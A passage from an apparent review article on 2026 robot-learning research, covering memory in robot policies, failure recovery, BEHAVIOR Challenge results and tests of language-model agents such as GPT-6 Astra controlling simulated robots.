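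The long-term part of the memory is a short text summary of what has happened so far, which the high-level policy rewrites each time it chooses a subtask. If the summary mentions a plate in the cabinet and the robot has just picked up a bowl, the policy adds the bowl. To create training examples, the researchers gave a language model the labelled subtasks from each recording and whether each had succeeded, and asked it to keep only what would matter later. For example, "I placed three bowls in the top right cabinet" can replace a description of each bowl.

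The two longest tests required up to fifteen minutes of memory. In one, the robot had to fetch the ingredients and cookware for a recipe from cabinets, drawers and a refrigerator. It had trained on 42 recipes and was tested on five of them in kitchens and with objects it hadn't seen before. In the other, it had to clean a kitchen, which included washing both sides of the dishes, wiping counters and closing the cabinets afterwards. The researchers scored each policy's progress over ten attempts at each recipe and ten at the cleaning task.

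π0.6 struggled with both tasks without memory and did much better with MEM. Taking away either half of the memory also hurt. A robot without the video sometimes couldn't tell how long it had been washing a plate and got stuck, while a robot without the text lost track of the recipe or of doors that it had opened.

In shorter tests, the model without memory could often only guess. When it had to find an object that a person had put in one of four drawers, it succeeded 25% of the time, the rate expected by chance.

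These comparisons are better evidence about memory than the LongBench scores because they change fewer things at once, although they come from the company that makes the model. The two sets of results are also compatible. Physical Intelligence warns that badly designed memory can make a robot perform worse through "causal confusion", where a policy learns misleading correlations from the past. For example, a policy that sees its own previous movements may learn to continue them instead of reacting to the scene.

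Torne and colleagues think their varied training data, which included internet videos and robot recordings of differing quality, prevented this. The robot used the video memory noticeably less well when they introduced it only in the final phase of training. The hundred similar demonstrations per task in LongBench may be too few to teach a policy what to remember.

### When a finished step spoils the next one

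A step can succeed and still make the task fail. For example, a robot might pick up a bottle by the neck, which completes the step "pick up the bottle", but then be unable to pour from that grip. Researchers use the term "skill-chaining problem" for the difficulty of getting one skill to end where the next can begin.

*Long-VLA* treats part of it as a problem of position. Its researchers took an existing policy and trained a second one just to move the arm into place before each contact with an object. On five-task CALVIN chains, this raised the share that got through three tasks from 71.9% to 87.5%, but the share that finished all five went only from 51.1% to 54.2%. (All the percentages for the two-policy version are multiples of 1/24, so the test may have used as few as 24 chains.)

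The researchers then put both phases into one model, which relies on a fixed camera while the arm is moving and on the gripper's camera during contact. When a real robot had to put eight blocks into a bowl one after another, the average number it placed rose from 2.3 to 5.5, but it still placed all eight in only about a quarter of attempts.

Better positioning doesn't help much if a policy's training data contains few examples of the situation it is in. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence*, counted such situations in the 20,000 BEHAVIOR demonstrations. In one task, packing a toolbox, 30 recordings show someone picking up a drill and putting it in. But the two operations just before this vary so much that the recordings contain 16 different histories, with one to five examples of each.

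The demonstrations for 97 tasks contain 6,849 distinct combinations of an operation change and the two operations before it. Almost 63% of these combinations appear in five demonstrations or fewer, but they account for only 3.7% of all occurrences. An average demonstration contains about ten occurrences, so if the rare ones were spread evenly, about a third of the demonstrations would include at least one. A robot that makes mistakes will probably encounter unusual sequences of operations more often than that.

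This may be why giving a robot its subtasks one at a time doesn't always help. Cai and colleagues found that subtasks raised success on long real-robot chores. But in Liang and colleagues' simulated test with twelve BEHAVIOR tasks, a policy given only the full instruction completed 55 of 120 attempts, while one also given the current subtask by a vision-language model completed 37.

Withholding the subtasks from the second policy barely changed its success rate, which went from 30.8% to 30.0%. So the difference seems to come mostly from how the policy was trained, and less from bad subtasks during the test. Using simulator data to judge when one step had finished and the next could start didn't help either. The policy then completed 25.0% of attempts with the steps in a fixed order and 27.5% when the order could change. Liang and colleagues conclude that policies should train on whole tasks,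 so that they learn how one operation has to end for the next to work.

### Training data with few recoveries

A policy trained on demonstrations with few failures, such as BEHAVIOR's, is poorly prepared for its own failures. Torne and colleagues saw this when they tried a simpler text memory that listed every previous subtask. In most training recordings, "pick up bowl" appears once, followed by "place bowl in cabinet". When the robot missed the bowl three times, the list contained "pick up bowl" three times in a row, which the high-level policy had rarely seen, and performance suffered. MEM's summary avoids this problem because it doesn't change until the robot has the bowl.

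The researchers also added examples of recovering from mistakes to the training data. In some, a person stepped in after the robot failed to grasp a chopstick and showed it how to adjust its height. In others, someone found out which way a refrigerator door opened. The researchers trained π0.6 on these corrections both with and without memory. Only the version with memory had a record of what it had just tried, and it was much better at switching to a different approach.

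A²-MEAS, the system that Liang and colleagues built, is a more elaborate attempt at recovery. Its base policy, A²-WLA, is a VLA with a short visual history and a world model. It plans 50 small movements at a time, executes at most 32 of them, which takes about a second, and looks again. A separate vision-language model called MetaBrain keeps track of the goal. If something goes wrong, the correction works as follows:

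1. The robot pauses, and MetaBrain reviews the images and movements since the last point at which everything was in order.
2. It consults other programs that locate and track objects. An object between the fingers may not be securely held, for example, so one check is whether it moves with the hand.
3. MetaBrain writes an instruction for the next attempt. If a coffee filter has slipped off the rim of a cup, this might be to lift it, line it up with the opening and lower it again.
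4. The base policy proposes what it would do without any help.
5. A neural network combines the instruction, the object locations, the recent history and this proposal into a list of numbers, the correction code.
6. A small added network, the Adapter, uses the code to change the base policy's movements. The robot executes part of the result and checks whether it worked.

In symbols, the Adapter changes the base policy's internal state h, about halfway through its calculation of the movements:

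h′ = h + α × C(h, c)

Here c is the correction code, C is the Adapter's output and α is a learned scale. The base policy's weights stay the same. A²-MEAS allows three physical retries and 60 seconds for each failure.

Liang and colleagues trained the Adapter on moments in the demonstrations when the base policy's proposals differed sharply from what the human did next. The Adapter therefore learned from mistakes that the policy was about to make, in scenes where the objects were still in place. They acknowledge that real failures look different because the objects have already moved.

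### How much correction adds

The main test covers 100 simulated BEHAVIOR tasks, with ten attempts at each. The team produced the figures itself, using the public version of the tasks and records it selected from its evaluation batches.

| System | Q-score | Full-task success | Tasks completed at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| One base policy for all tasks | 0.460 | 27.2% | 70 |
| Base policies specialised by task | 0.604 | 40.6% | 80 |
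| Specialised policies with correction | 0.641 | 45.4% | 88 |

Correction added 4.8 percentage points, compared with 13.4 points from specialised policies. On the organisers' hidden test, full-task success was 32.05% with correction and 30.95% without it. Because of a memory limit on that test, the team replaced MetaBrain's 27-billion-parameter model with a 2-billion-parameter one, which sometimes interrupted the robot unnecessarily. The larger model might have done better, but the verified gain is 1.1 points.

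Even with correction, just 11 of the 100 tasks, including cooking hot dogs, succeeded in all ten attempts. Cooking bacon and packing food from the table into the refrigerator each succeeded twice. A food-storage task had a Q-score of 0.84 and one full success.

Two smaller tests better isolate the Adapter's contribution because they use the same base policy throughout. On twelve tasks with 120 attempts, the Adapter raised full-task success from 41.7% to 52.5%. On new starting arrangements of the same tasks, completions rose from 61 to 70 out of 120. Neither gain is large for that many attempts, though both tests showed an improvement. When the researchers cut the Adapter's history to a single record, success in the first test fell to 44.2%, so most of the gain depended on having a longer history of what the robot had tried.

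Repairing a step also doesn't guarantee that the system will finish the task. In attempts where the system tried to intervene, it restored the required physical condition 54.9% of the time and completed the task 43.7% of the time. A simpler method, which calculated a geometric correction to the gripper's path, restored the condition in 52.1% of the attempts where it intervened and completed the task in 45.2%. The two methods intervened in different attempts, so these results don't show that the simpler one is better, but they do suggest that a higher recovery rate need not lead to more finished tasks.

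Correction helps only slightly on short tasks. It raised average success on RoboTwin 2.0, a set of simulated two-arm tasks, from 93.98% to 95.05%. The researchers switched it off for tabletop trials on real robots, so those results are evidence for the base policy alone. Across twelve household tasks with 20 attempts each, A²-WLA succeeded 57.9% of the time, compared with 26.7% for π0.5. The results fit the findings on memory, where extending the visual history from two frames to six raised success from 47.1% to 54.2%. Some tasks remained difficult, such as fetching and returning medicine, which succeeded in 4 of 20 attempts.

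### The second attempt

One experiment used a real robot that makes pour-over coffee. It has made more than a hundred cups, each taking about four minutes. The researchers chose two steps where a failed grasp can hold up the whole task: placing the filter on the cup and removing it afterwards. They started each trial after a failed grasp, once the robot had moved back, and ran 100 trials per condition.

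With the Adapter switched off, the same base policy tried again and completed the first of these steps in 14% of trials and the second in 8%. With the Adapter on, completion rose to 94% and 82%. This Adapter was a smaller version that sees the current scene and the history of the failure, but not the full correction code, and it had trained on recorded corrections from the robot. The result therefore supports learning from failures more than it supports the whole A²-MEAS design. It also covers only two steps that the researchers chose, and doesn't measure how often the robot finished a cup.

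Still, the comparison casts doubt on the retry calculation's assumption that a second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first. If the first attempt succeeds with probability p and the second with probability r, the success rate per step is p + (1 − p) × r. The table applies the measured values of r to an invented task with twenty steps and 95% success on each first attempt.

| Chance that the retry works | Success per step | Success over 20 steps |
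|---|---|---|
| No retry | 95.0% | 36% |
| 8% (filter removal, base policy) | 95.4% | 39% |
| 14% (filter placement, base policy) | 95.7% | 42% |
| 82% (filter removal, with Adapter) | 99.1% | 83% |
| 94% (filter placement, with Adapter) | 99.7% | 94% |
| 95% (independent retry) | 99.75% | 95% |

A robot gains almost nothing from retrying a failed grasp unless it does something substantially different the second time.

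Base policies can sometimes recover from mistakes unaided. In one simulated run, A²-WLA dropped a boxing glove on the way to the washing machine, picked it up and finished the task, although the demonstrations for that task contained no such recovery. In two other runs, it regrasped a bottle and an ear of corn, respectively, but ran out of time because of repeated attempts.

After other failures, the robot can't try again. Liang and colleagues describe runs in which a garden cart tipped over, a lamp fell into a gap between pieces of furniture, and chopped food scattered into the sink. The robot may have been unable to reach the lamp, in which case r would be zero even with a perfect diagnosis.

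## How many full household tasks can trained robot policies finish in simulation?

The BEHAVIOR competition scores entries on complete household tasks. The winning entry finished the task in 12.4% of attempts in 2025 and 48.2% in 2026. The tasks and rules changed between the two years, so the results are only partly comparable.

### The competition

The BEHAVIOR Challenge (2026) set 100 tasks in seven simulated homes. The default robot, a Galaxea R1Pro, has a base that can drive in any direction, a bending torso and two seven-jointed arms with grippers. The policy controls all of these by sending the robot 23 numbers 30 times per simulated second.

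During a test, the policy receives colour and depth images from cameras in the robot's head and on each wrist, along with readings from its joints. The rules forbid using information that only the simulator has, such as the exact position of an object or of the robot in the house, though teams can use it in training.

Each task comes with 200 demonstrations and a separate set of test arrangements, in which the goal is the same but the objects and the robot start in different places. Teams report results on ten public arrangements per task, with one attempt at each, and may not combine the best results from several runs. The organisers then run the leading entries on hidden arrangements, and those scores decide the ranking.

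### The results

In 2025, 18 teams entered, and five completed no tasks on the public arrangements. The Robot Learning Collective, the team of Larchenko, Zarin and Karnatak, won with a full-task success rate that corresponds to 62 of 500 hidden attempts. Some other teams scored noticeably lower on the hidden arrangements than on the public ones. For example, a Huawei team called The North Star finished fourth after its Q-score fell from 0.170 to 0.120.

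A team with the same name won in 2026. *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K*, the report by the second-placed team, IF1001, lists the top six from the official leaderboard. The table shows hidden-test scores for both years.

| Year and place | Team | Q-score | Full-task success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, 1st | Robot Learning Collective | 0.260 | 12.4% |
| 2025, 2nd | Comet (NVIDIA) | 0.251 | 11.4% |
| 2025, 3rd | SimpleAI Robot | 0.159 | 10.8% |
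| 2026, 1st | The North Star | 0.683 | 48.2% |
| 2026, 2nd | IF1001 | 0.615 | 41.2% |
| 2026, 3rd | Cyber | 0.596 | 39.6% |
| 2026, 4th | Anyverse | 0.498 | 32.0% |
| 2026, 5th | Autolab | 0.495 | 30.9% |
| 2026, 6th | XYRobot | 0.484 | 28.9% |

Each entry attempts 100 tasks in 20 hidden arrangements each, or 2,000 attempts in total, so its score has a standard error of about 1.1 percentage points. The winner's lead is too large to be luck, but IF1001 and Cyber might rank in the opposite order in another test. Anyverse and Autolab are both versions of A²-MEAS, but only Anyverse uses the correction system.

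The leaderboard lists the winner's method as a hierarchical form of "physical RSI" (recursive self-improvement). It is unclear from this label what the system improves or how. IF1001's method is much better documented.

### How much of the rise is progress?

| Condition | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 50 | 100 |
| Simulated homes | 3 | 7 |
| Average human demonstration | 6 min 37 s | 5 min 52 s |
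| Time limit | 2 × average demonstration | 1.5 × average demonstration |
| Labels showing which pixels belong to which object | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Robot | R1Pro | Any that the simulator supports |

Some of these changes make the test harder and others make it easier. The 50 added tasks brought down the average demonstration length, since their demonstrations average about 5 minutes 6 seconds (my calculation from the two averages). The new tasks also seem slightly easier, since in its own tests IF1001 completed 43.8% of attempts at them and 38.1% at the old ones.

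The 50 old tasks therefore allow a fairer comparison. On public arrangements, the 2025 winner completed 11.2% of attempts at them, with a Q-score of 0.261. IF1001 completed 38.1%, with a Q-score of 0.588, using three-quarters of the time allowance and no object labels. Full-task success on the same tasks more than tripled in a year, and the stricter conditions can't explain the rise.

The shorter limit may have mattered less than it appears, because the policies now work faster than the people who recorded the demonstrations. IF1001 speeds up its predicted movements before executing them. Across 60 tasks, its successful attempts took an average of 211 seconds with its fastest method, compared with 313 seconds for the human operators. (Steering a robot remotely is much slower than doing the chore by hand.)

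In *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks*, Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues (2026) trained π0.5, the VLA behind their 2025 entry, for longer. Their Q-score on the 50 shared tasks rose from 0.260 to 0.371. A single policy covered all 100 tasks, whereas the 2025 entry had divided 50 tasks among four versions of the model. These figures are for the learned policy alone. Their full 2026 submission, which placed ninth, also handed 14 tasks to GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose language model.

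The team can't say how much of the gain came from longer training, because the policy had also been trained on demonstrations of 50 more tasks, and the team had fixed bugs and changed parts of the model. The simulator version also differed, though the team saw no meaningful effect from that. The team measured the 2026 score itself, using the public arrangements.

Their review of failures is more informative about planning. On ten tasks they examined in both years, full success rose from 20% to 36%. Failures caused by doing steps in the wrong order fell from 13.0 to 6.7, with an attempt that had several causes counted partly towards each. Failures of dexterity, mostly inaccurate grasping and placing, stayed at about 30.

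Larchenko and colleagues traced many of the 2025 ordering errors to the demonstrations, in which operators often kept moving for a while after finishing the task. The policy had trained on those moments too, and it seems to have learned to stop before the goal was complete. In 2026 the researchers cut each recording at the point of success. They also replaced equal time slices with semantic stages, which may have helped.

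The policy still makes some ordering errors. If it skips an early step, it may be unable to continue, for instance when it reaches a closed refrigerator with both hands full. In a book-packing task, it sometimes picked up the books before putting the box in position, even though its stage signal was correct.

However, the policy sometimes adapts sensibly. After putting a trash bin down too early, it skipped the usual step of picking the bin up and dropped a can straight into it. None of its demonstrations showed recovery from a mistake.

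### Inside the second-place system

IF1001, a team mainly from the Chinese company Intellifusion, built its system around Cosmos 3, a 2026 model from NVIDIA. It used the model as a world action model, which generates a short video of what the cameras should see next, along with the movements that would produce it. Predicting both gives the model more to learn from each demonstration than a VLA has, because the model must also learn how the scene responds.

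The system works in a loop:

1. The model receives the current camera images, images from one and two seconds earlier, the robot's joint positions and the task instruction.
2. A separate progress estimator guesses the current stage. Each task has between 5 and 15 stages, cut as equal slices of the demonstrations. The system moves to the next stage when two of the last three guesses name it, and normally goes back only when all three name the previous one.
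3. A second part of the estimator looks at the last 32 seconds of joint readings and recent images from the head camera. It decides whether the robot is driving or handling something, and names the current skill and objects.
4. A router then chooses an adapter, a small set of extra weights that changes the model's behaviour while the main weights stay fixed. There are four for skills (picking, placing, opening and closing) and 17 for groups of tasks.
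5. The model generates five versions of the next two seconds or so. The system either averages the five sets of movements, with a majority vote on whether each gripper should be open or closed, or takes the set that is most like the others.
6. The robot usually executes about 0.7 or 1.3 seconds of the result and looks again. A set of rules, derived from the demonstrations, reopens a gripper that has closed when it should be open.

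A policy can confuse seventeen of the tasks because they start in the same kitchen, where the first camera images look much the same whether the robot should cook cabbage or put away dishes. IF1001 put each of these tasks in a different group so that no adapter had to learn two tasks that start in the same room.

The model predicts five futures, and the system checks whether the movements agree, not which future comes closest to the goal. The search in τ0-VLA, by contrast, rates predicted results before choosing a subtask. IF1001's intermediate steps come from the demonstrations, through the time slices and the human skill labels, and during a task the system identifies which step it has reached.

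In one comparison, a crude estimate of progress worked nearly as well as a trained one. A clock that divided the time limit into stages gave 25.2% full-task success, while the trained stage estimator gave 26.9%. On 24 tasks where the named skill was a good guide to the stage, using the skill instead of the estimator raised success from 52.5% to 56.3%.

Larger gains came with adapters and settings chosen for particular tasks. The scores below are from the public arrangements.

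| Version of IF1001's system | Q-score | Full-task success |
|---|---|---|
| One model for all tasks | 0.434 | 21.3% |
| With adapters for task groups | 0.494 | 26.9% |
| Best settings for each task, with skill adapters | 0.581 | 38.1% |
| Final system, average of three rounds | 0.613 | 40.9% |

The team picked its settings using results from the public arrangements, which could have inflated the scores in the table's later rows. The score of 41.2% on the hidden test suggests this wasn't a serious problem, although the submitted system was slightly more elaborate than the one in the table.

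IF1001 improved substantially when it switched from π0.5 to a world action model, and concludes that such models are a capable basis for household robots. That may be right, but the choice of model explains less of the final ranking than the headline scores suggest. On the 100 tasks, Larchenko and colleagues' single π0.5-based policy scored 0.392, IF1001's single model 0.434, and A²-MEAS's single base policy 0.460. Both IF1001 and the A²-MEAS team scored above 0.6 on the public arrangements only after specialising by task, which is possible when teams know the tasks in advance.

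### Which chores succeed?

IF1001 ran every task 30 times, using ten arrangements in three rounds. Eight tasks had no successful runs, another 17 had one to three, and 16 had at least 24.

| Activity | Successes out of 30 | Average Q-score |
|---|---|---|
| Picking up trash | 30 | 1.00 |
| Store honey | 30 | 1.00 |
| Make microwave popcorn | 29 | 0.97 |
| Clean boxing gloves | 28 | 0.97 |
| Cook hot dogs | 26 | 0.90 |
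| Clearing food from table into fridge | 14 | 0.71 |
| Cook bacon | 5 | 0.45 |
| Sorting vegetables | 1 | 0.71 |
| Putting up Christmas decorations | 0 | 0.49 |
| Picking up toys | 0 | 0.45 |
| Getting organized for work | 0 | 0.08 |
| Clean a trumpet | 0 | 0.00 |

The other four tasks with no successes were cleaning up a desk, making pizza, clearing branches and twigs, and polishing shoes. Sorting vegetables had the same average Q-score as packing food into the refrigerator but only one success.

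Longer tasks fail more often. IF1001 compares the speed of two methods on 60 tasks that both completed at least once. People take an average of 313 seconds to do these tasks. Given the average for all 100 tasks, the other 40 must take people about 409 seconds on average.

To see whether length could be the whole explanation, suppose the robot had the same chance of failing in every second of every task. IF1001's 38.1% success on the old tasks, which average 397 seconds, would then give this formula for a task of t seconds:

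P(t) = 0.381^(t/397)

| Task | Average human time | Predicted from length | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 50 new tasks | 306 s | 48% | 44% |
| Cook bacon | 256 s | 54% | 17% |
| Clearing food from table into fridge | 436 s | 35% | 47% |

The formula predicts the average success rate of the new tasks reasonably well, but it does badly on the two individual tasks. Cooking bacon is much shorter than packing the food away, yet it succeeds about a third as often. Fitting one curve to an average over 50 tasks is crude, but a better fit would still predict more success on the shorter task. The formula also can't produce extremes such as the eight tasks that failed 30 times in a row. It predicts about 12% success for even the longest task in the competition, at 14 to 15 minutes, and a task with that success rate would have only about a 2% chance of failing all 30 times.

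Success must depend partly on the task itself. Several of the tasks with the lowest success rates require parts to fit together precisely, and a part that is almost attached earns no credit. Attaching a camera to a tripod and installing smoke detectors each succeeded in 2 of 30 attempts, and making cabinet doors succeeded in 4.

The robot fails at other tasks because it has to handle many objects and can go wrong with any one of them. "Picking up toys" sounds similar to "picking up trash", but its partial scores fit a goal with six conditions, and the robot met fewer than three on average.

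Reliability is a further problem. IF1001 reports that its system solved 79.5% of arrangements at least once across all its earlier tests, which used various settings. The team sees this as evidence of considerable potential. It does show that few arrangements are physically beyond the robot, but the figure would grow with more tests even if the robot never improved. For example, a task with a 20% chance of success on each attempt has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. A robot in a home may not be able to try again, because a failed attempt can use up ingredients such as eggs.

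### From the simulator to a kitchen

The BEHAVIOR Challenge organisers argue that their simulator brings robots closer to real-world ability because it includes cloth, liquids, heating and cutting as well as solid objects. But no part of the ranking uses a real robot, so the scores can't show whether a policy that pours simulated water could pour water from a real jug.

Unlike a real home, the simulated one also pauses while the policy computes. IF1001's system ran at just over four steps a second when it handled one simulation at a time. To keep up in a real kitchen, it would need faster hardware to reach 30 steps a second, or the robot would have to move more slowly.

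Small differences in rendering can matter even inside the simulator. BEHAVIOR advised teams not to use a faster rendering method because it created visual flaws that their policies might not have seen in training. However, Larchenko and colleagues found no measurable effect from rendering camera images at a lower resolution during development, with 28 successes out of 50 in one condition and 30 in the other.

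The bacon task suggests a more worrying sensitivity, to a change in shelf height that a person would easily handle. Larchenko and colleagues' Q-score on the task fell from 0.757 in 2025 to zero in 2026, their only significant decline. In all 199 training demonstrations, the tray of bacon was at the same height in the refrigerator, but in seven of the ten test arrangements it was on a shelf about 41 centimetres lower. They think the mismatch probably contributed, though it can't be the full explanation because the policy also failed in the other three arrangements.

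The competition also provides 200 recorded demonstrations of every task, so a policy can learn the order of the steps by imitation, and a high score doesn't require much reasoning about what to do. The organisers nevertheless describe the competition as a test of high-level reasoning combined with navigation and two-handed manipulation. Their rules do allow planners that use no demonstrations.

Larchenko and colleagues' policy receives a learned code for each of the 100 tasks instead of an instruction. The team initialized the codes for the 50 new tasks from those of similar old tasks, then trained on the new demonstrations. For example, the code for freezing fruit started from the one for freezing pies. IF1001's model receives both the instruction and a task code, and several of its settings depend on the task. Neither team tested a goal that was missing from its training data.

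Running the leading systems on some of BEHAVIOR's 900 or so other activities, without new demonstrations, would test that ability directly. However, Larchenko and colleagues' policy would first need a code for each added activity.

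## Can general-purpose language models plan for and control robots?

The trained policies in the BEHAVIOR competition learned both the movements and the order of the steps from recordings. General-purpose language models can usually list the steps of a chore that nobody has recorded, but they haven't been trained on the movements of any particular robot. A language-model agent is a model of this kind that acts by calling tools or writing code. In 2026 several groups let such agents control robots with no trained policy in between.

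When an agent like this fails, the plan or the movement could be at fault. A simulator can separate the two by carrying out the movements itself.

### Planning without the movement

Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2026) took this approach in *When Robots Do the Chores* with LongAct, a set of 300 household tasks in simulated homes with several rooms. In one task, the agent has to prepare a bedroom desk for studying by fetching a laptop, a mug of pens and some coffee, and switching on the lamp. Tasks have nine goals on average and often take agents more than 2,000 steps.

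The agent moves 5 centimetres or turns 30 degrees at a time. A single command picks up, puts down, opens, closes, switches on, switches off or slices an object, so the agent never has to work out a grip. The simulator also supplies exact distances and marks which pixels belong to which object. The agent still has to interpret the request, find objects, remember where they are and do the steps in a workable order.

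Vision-language models on their own did very little of this, so Zhu and colleagues built an agent called HoloMind around them:

1. A high-level planner turns the instruction into a graph of goals, with links showing which goals must come first.
2. A low-level planner breaks the next goal into subgoals. If the agent doesn't yet know where an object is, the first subgoal is to look for it.
3. An executor translates each subgoal into calls to ready-made functions for moving around and handling objects.
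4. A critic compares the result with the plan. It can let the agent continue, order a small correction or ask for a new plan.

In the table, goal completion is the share of objects that end up in the required state.

| Who or what did the tasks | Goal completion | Full-task success |
|---|---|---|
| Person with keyboard and mouse | 92.9% | 66.7% |
| GPT-5 in HoloMind | 59.0% | 16.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B in HoloMind | 51.2% | 15.0% |
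| Qwen3-VL-32B alone | 6.1% | 0% |

People left a third of the tasks unfinished, so 100% isn't a realistic standard. GPT-5 was still far behind them, even though the simulator handled gripping for it. Its successes were concentrated in certain tasks. If it had instead had an independent 59% chance of meeting each of nine conditions, it would have finished only 0.59⁹ ≈ 0.9% of tasks.

In tests of HoloMind, a smaller model could apparently divide a chore into goals fairly well, but had more trouble working out the concrete steps for each one. Zhu and colleagues started with a version that used the smaller model throughout, then upgraded one component at a time. A better high-level planner raised goal completion only from 24.5% to 26.3%, while a better low-level planner raised it to 42.8%.

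A language model also sorted the failures by cause. It attributed 27.7% to planning, 26.0% to perception and memory, and 46.3% to execution. Execution errors presumably arise when the agent turns a sensible step into the wrong simulator commands, since a cup can't slip out of a gripper here. LongAct therefore doesn't measure planning alone.

The strongest model tested in LongAct was GPT-5, from 2025. LongAct shows that planning seriously limited that generation of models, even without difficult movements, but it doesn't show how far newer models have overcome this limit.

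### Moving the gripper directly

Early tests of language models with robots gave modest results. In 2025 Andon Labs tested several models on Butter-Bench, a multi-stage "pass the butter" challenge. According to a news summary by AllMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 40% and Claude Opus 4.1 scored 37%, both ahead of a Google model designed for robots.

In Project Fetch, also from 2025, teams of Anthropic employees worked with a robot dog, some with help from Claude and some without. In a 2026 follow-up, Anthropic found that newer models could do much of the work themselves, but still struggled to move a beach ball precisely. The project didn't test the lowest level of control, such as developing a policy that drives the motors.

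In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) tried a wider range of robot bodies and control methods, including direct motor commands. On a set of simulated tabletop tasks, successive models completed more of the subgoals, but full-task success stayed between 0 and 5.5%.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested it on the 42 simulated tasks of *RoboDojo* (2026), a benchmark that ranks trained policies for two-armed robots. At each turn, Astra received three camera images and the positions of the arms. It replied with a target position, angle and opening for one or both grippers, and conventional software calculated the joint movements. Astra had no ready-made skills for picking up or placing objects and could make at most 100 moves per attempt.

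Astra completed 472 of 2,100 attempts. Its RoboDojo score, which is the average of its results on five groups of tasks, was 22.5%, compared with 19.3% for the best of 40 trained policies. The last column of the table below shows the highest score in each group among the nine trained policies in the top ten.

| Group of tasks | GPT-6 Astra | Best trained policy in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended instructions | 31.0% | 4.3% |
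| Generalisation | 30.5% | 17.0% |
| Memory | 38.7% | 47.4% |
| Long-horizon | 8.3% | 32.3% |
| Precision | 4.0% | 20.4% |

The results for individual tasks show a clearer pattern. Astra arranged digits into the largest possible number in 60% of attempts and solved an equation with number blocks in 40%, while no trained policy exceeded 5% on either task. But Astra never inserted tubes into a rack, which the best trained policy did in 59% of attempts. In a mahjong-based task, Astra failed all 50 attempts, although one recording shows it choosing the correct tile. The best trained policy succeeded in 90% of attempts at that task.

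The low long-horizon score is harder to interpret, because those tasks combine many steps with accurate handling. Astra may have planned well and run out of moves, or it may have lost track of the task. Zhang and colleagues also gave Astra a written description of each task and the stages that earn partial credit, which amounts to a partial list of subgoals. The trained policies didn't have this information.

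GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, succeeded in only 0.9% of attempts with the same tools. Results from older models are therefore a poor guide to what the newest can do, and Astra's results are weak evidence about language models in general.

### More information and more time

A group of researchers that includes SenseNova then gave Astra much more help. In *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026), they let it study the recordings normally used to train a policy. Before the test, Astra wrote itself a package for each task, typically with instructions, example movements, reference images, short programs and advice on recovering from errors. The researchers then froze the package, so every attempt started with the same copy. The model's weights never changed.

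They also allowed up to ten times the usual number of steps. With both kinds of help, Astra completed 81.9% of its RoboDojo attempts, roughly three times its success rate within the normal limit. About three-quarters of the attempts unfinished at the normal limit eventually succeeded, because Astra could detect a failed grasp and try something else. Its low score under the official rules was therefore due in large part to having too few steps to correct mistakes.

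The results with the frozen packages seem to contradict those of Zhang and colleagues, who found that showing Astra a single demonstration lowered its success rate from 22.9% to 17.9%, or to 12.9% if the demonstration was in words. But that demonstration used a different arrangement of the same objects, and Astra may have copied positions that no longer applied. The packages, by contrast, drew on many recordings and included programs that adapted a stored movement to the current scene. Even so, the packages helped less when the test differed from the recordings. Of RoboDojo's five groups of tasks, Astra had its lowest success rate on the open-ended tasks, which had no recordings of their own.

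Astra also attempted all 100 BEHAVIOR tasks within the normal step limit, with one starting arrangement per task. *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K* reports that it completed 37% of them in this test, which the researchers ran themselves. With a single attempt at each of 100 tasks, the standard error is up to 4.8 percentage points, so Astra could be somewhat better or somewhat worse than the competition's second-placed policy, which scored 41.2% on the organisers' hidden test. The winner, at 48.2%, was probably ahead of Astra.

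For each task, preparation and testing together took an average of more than 400 minutes and 70 million tokens, the small pieces of text or image data that a model processes. At the team's rough rate of one dollar per million tokens, each task would cost about $70.

### Practice before the test

The BEHAVIOR agent that Larchenko and colleagues built also used GPT-6 Astra, but it practised in the simulator as well as studying recordings. In a practice session, Astra worked on training arrangements of one task:

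1. It read the instruction and the formal goal, and listed the hard parts, such as a grasp, a door or an insertion.
2. It saved the scene just before one of these parts, tried it, and checked which goal conditions held.
3. After several failures, it compared its movements with two or three human recordings, changed what differed, restored the saved scene and tried again.
4. When a part worked, it wrote down the exact commands and measurements.
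5. It then ran the whole task from the start, without restoring anything, and wrote a procedure for later use.

The team then froze the conversation and notes. In each test attempt, Astra started from a fresh copy of both and could no longer save scenes or check the goal conditions. It controlled the robot with short programs that could take a picture, measure the distance to any point in it, or send the robot one movement goal. A conventional controller turned each movement goal into 30 small actions per second and reported if the robot got stuck.

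These tools mattered more than the wording of the prompts. When Astra estimated positions from ordinary images, it missed grasps by centimetres. Measuring the positions with the depth camera solved that problem. The robot also fell over during long drives until the team limited its speed. Better measurements or tighter limits on the controller are enough to fix failures like these, which can look like a lack of physical understanding in the model.

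Practice transferred reasonably well to unfamiliar arrangements. In the last two days of development, Astra made 17 first attempts at training arrangements it hadn't practised on, with only its notes to help, and succeeded in eight. This is decent evidence that it had learned more than a fixed sequence of positions, although the task was the same.

On 14 tasks, Astra achieved an average Q-score of 0.639, compared with 0.108 for the team's trained policy. These tasks are not a fair sample of the 100, because the team chose ones where the policy was weak. For each task, the team also required either that Astra had done better in their own trials or that the policy scored about zero, in which case using Astra could hardly lower the score. Astra could do many chores that this policy couldn't, but its sixfold advantage may not hold on the other 86 tasks, where the policy averaged about 0.44.

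The gain across the whole competition is therefore much smaller. An improvement of 0.531 on 14 of 100 tasks adds about 0.074 to the average. This would raise the policy's overall score from 0.392 to about 0.466. The submission scored 0.446 because the team had time to include only 106 of the 140 Astra attempts. The team measured all these scores itself.

Astra still scored 1.0 on installing smoke detectors, compared with 0.10 for the team's trained policy. This was one of the close-fitting tasks that the second-placed policy rarely completed. So a language model with good measurements and some practice can do at least some precise work. Pouring and other fast movements remained difficult, and Astra sometimes knocked objects over or got stuck in a loop when a task looked finished but wasn't.

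A typical attempt by Astra took 38 minutes, about 17 times as long as the simulated events, and cost tens of dollars. Running the trained policy cost around 30 cents per attempt. The simulation pauses while Astra computes its next action, as it does for the trained policies.

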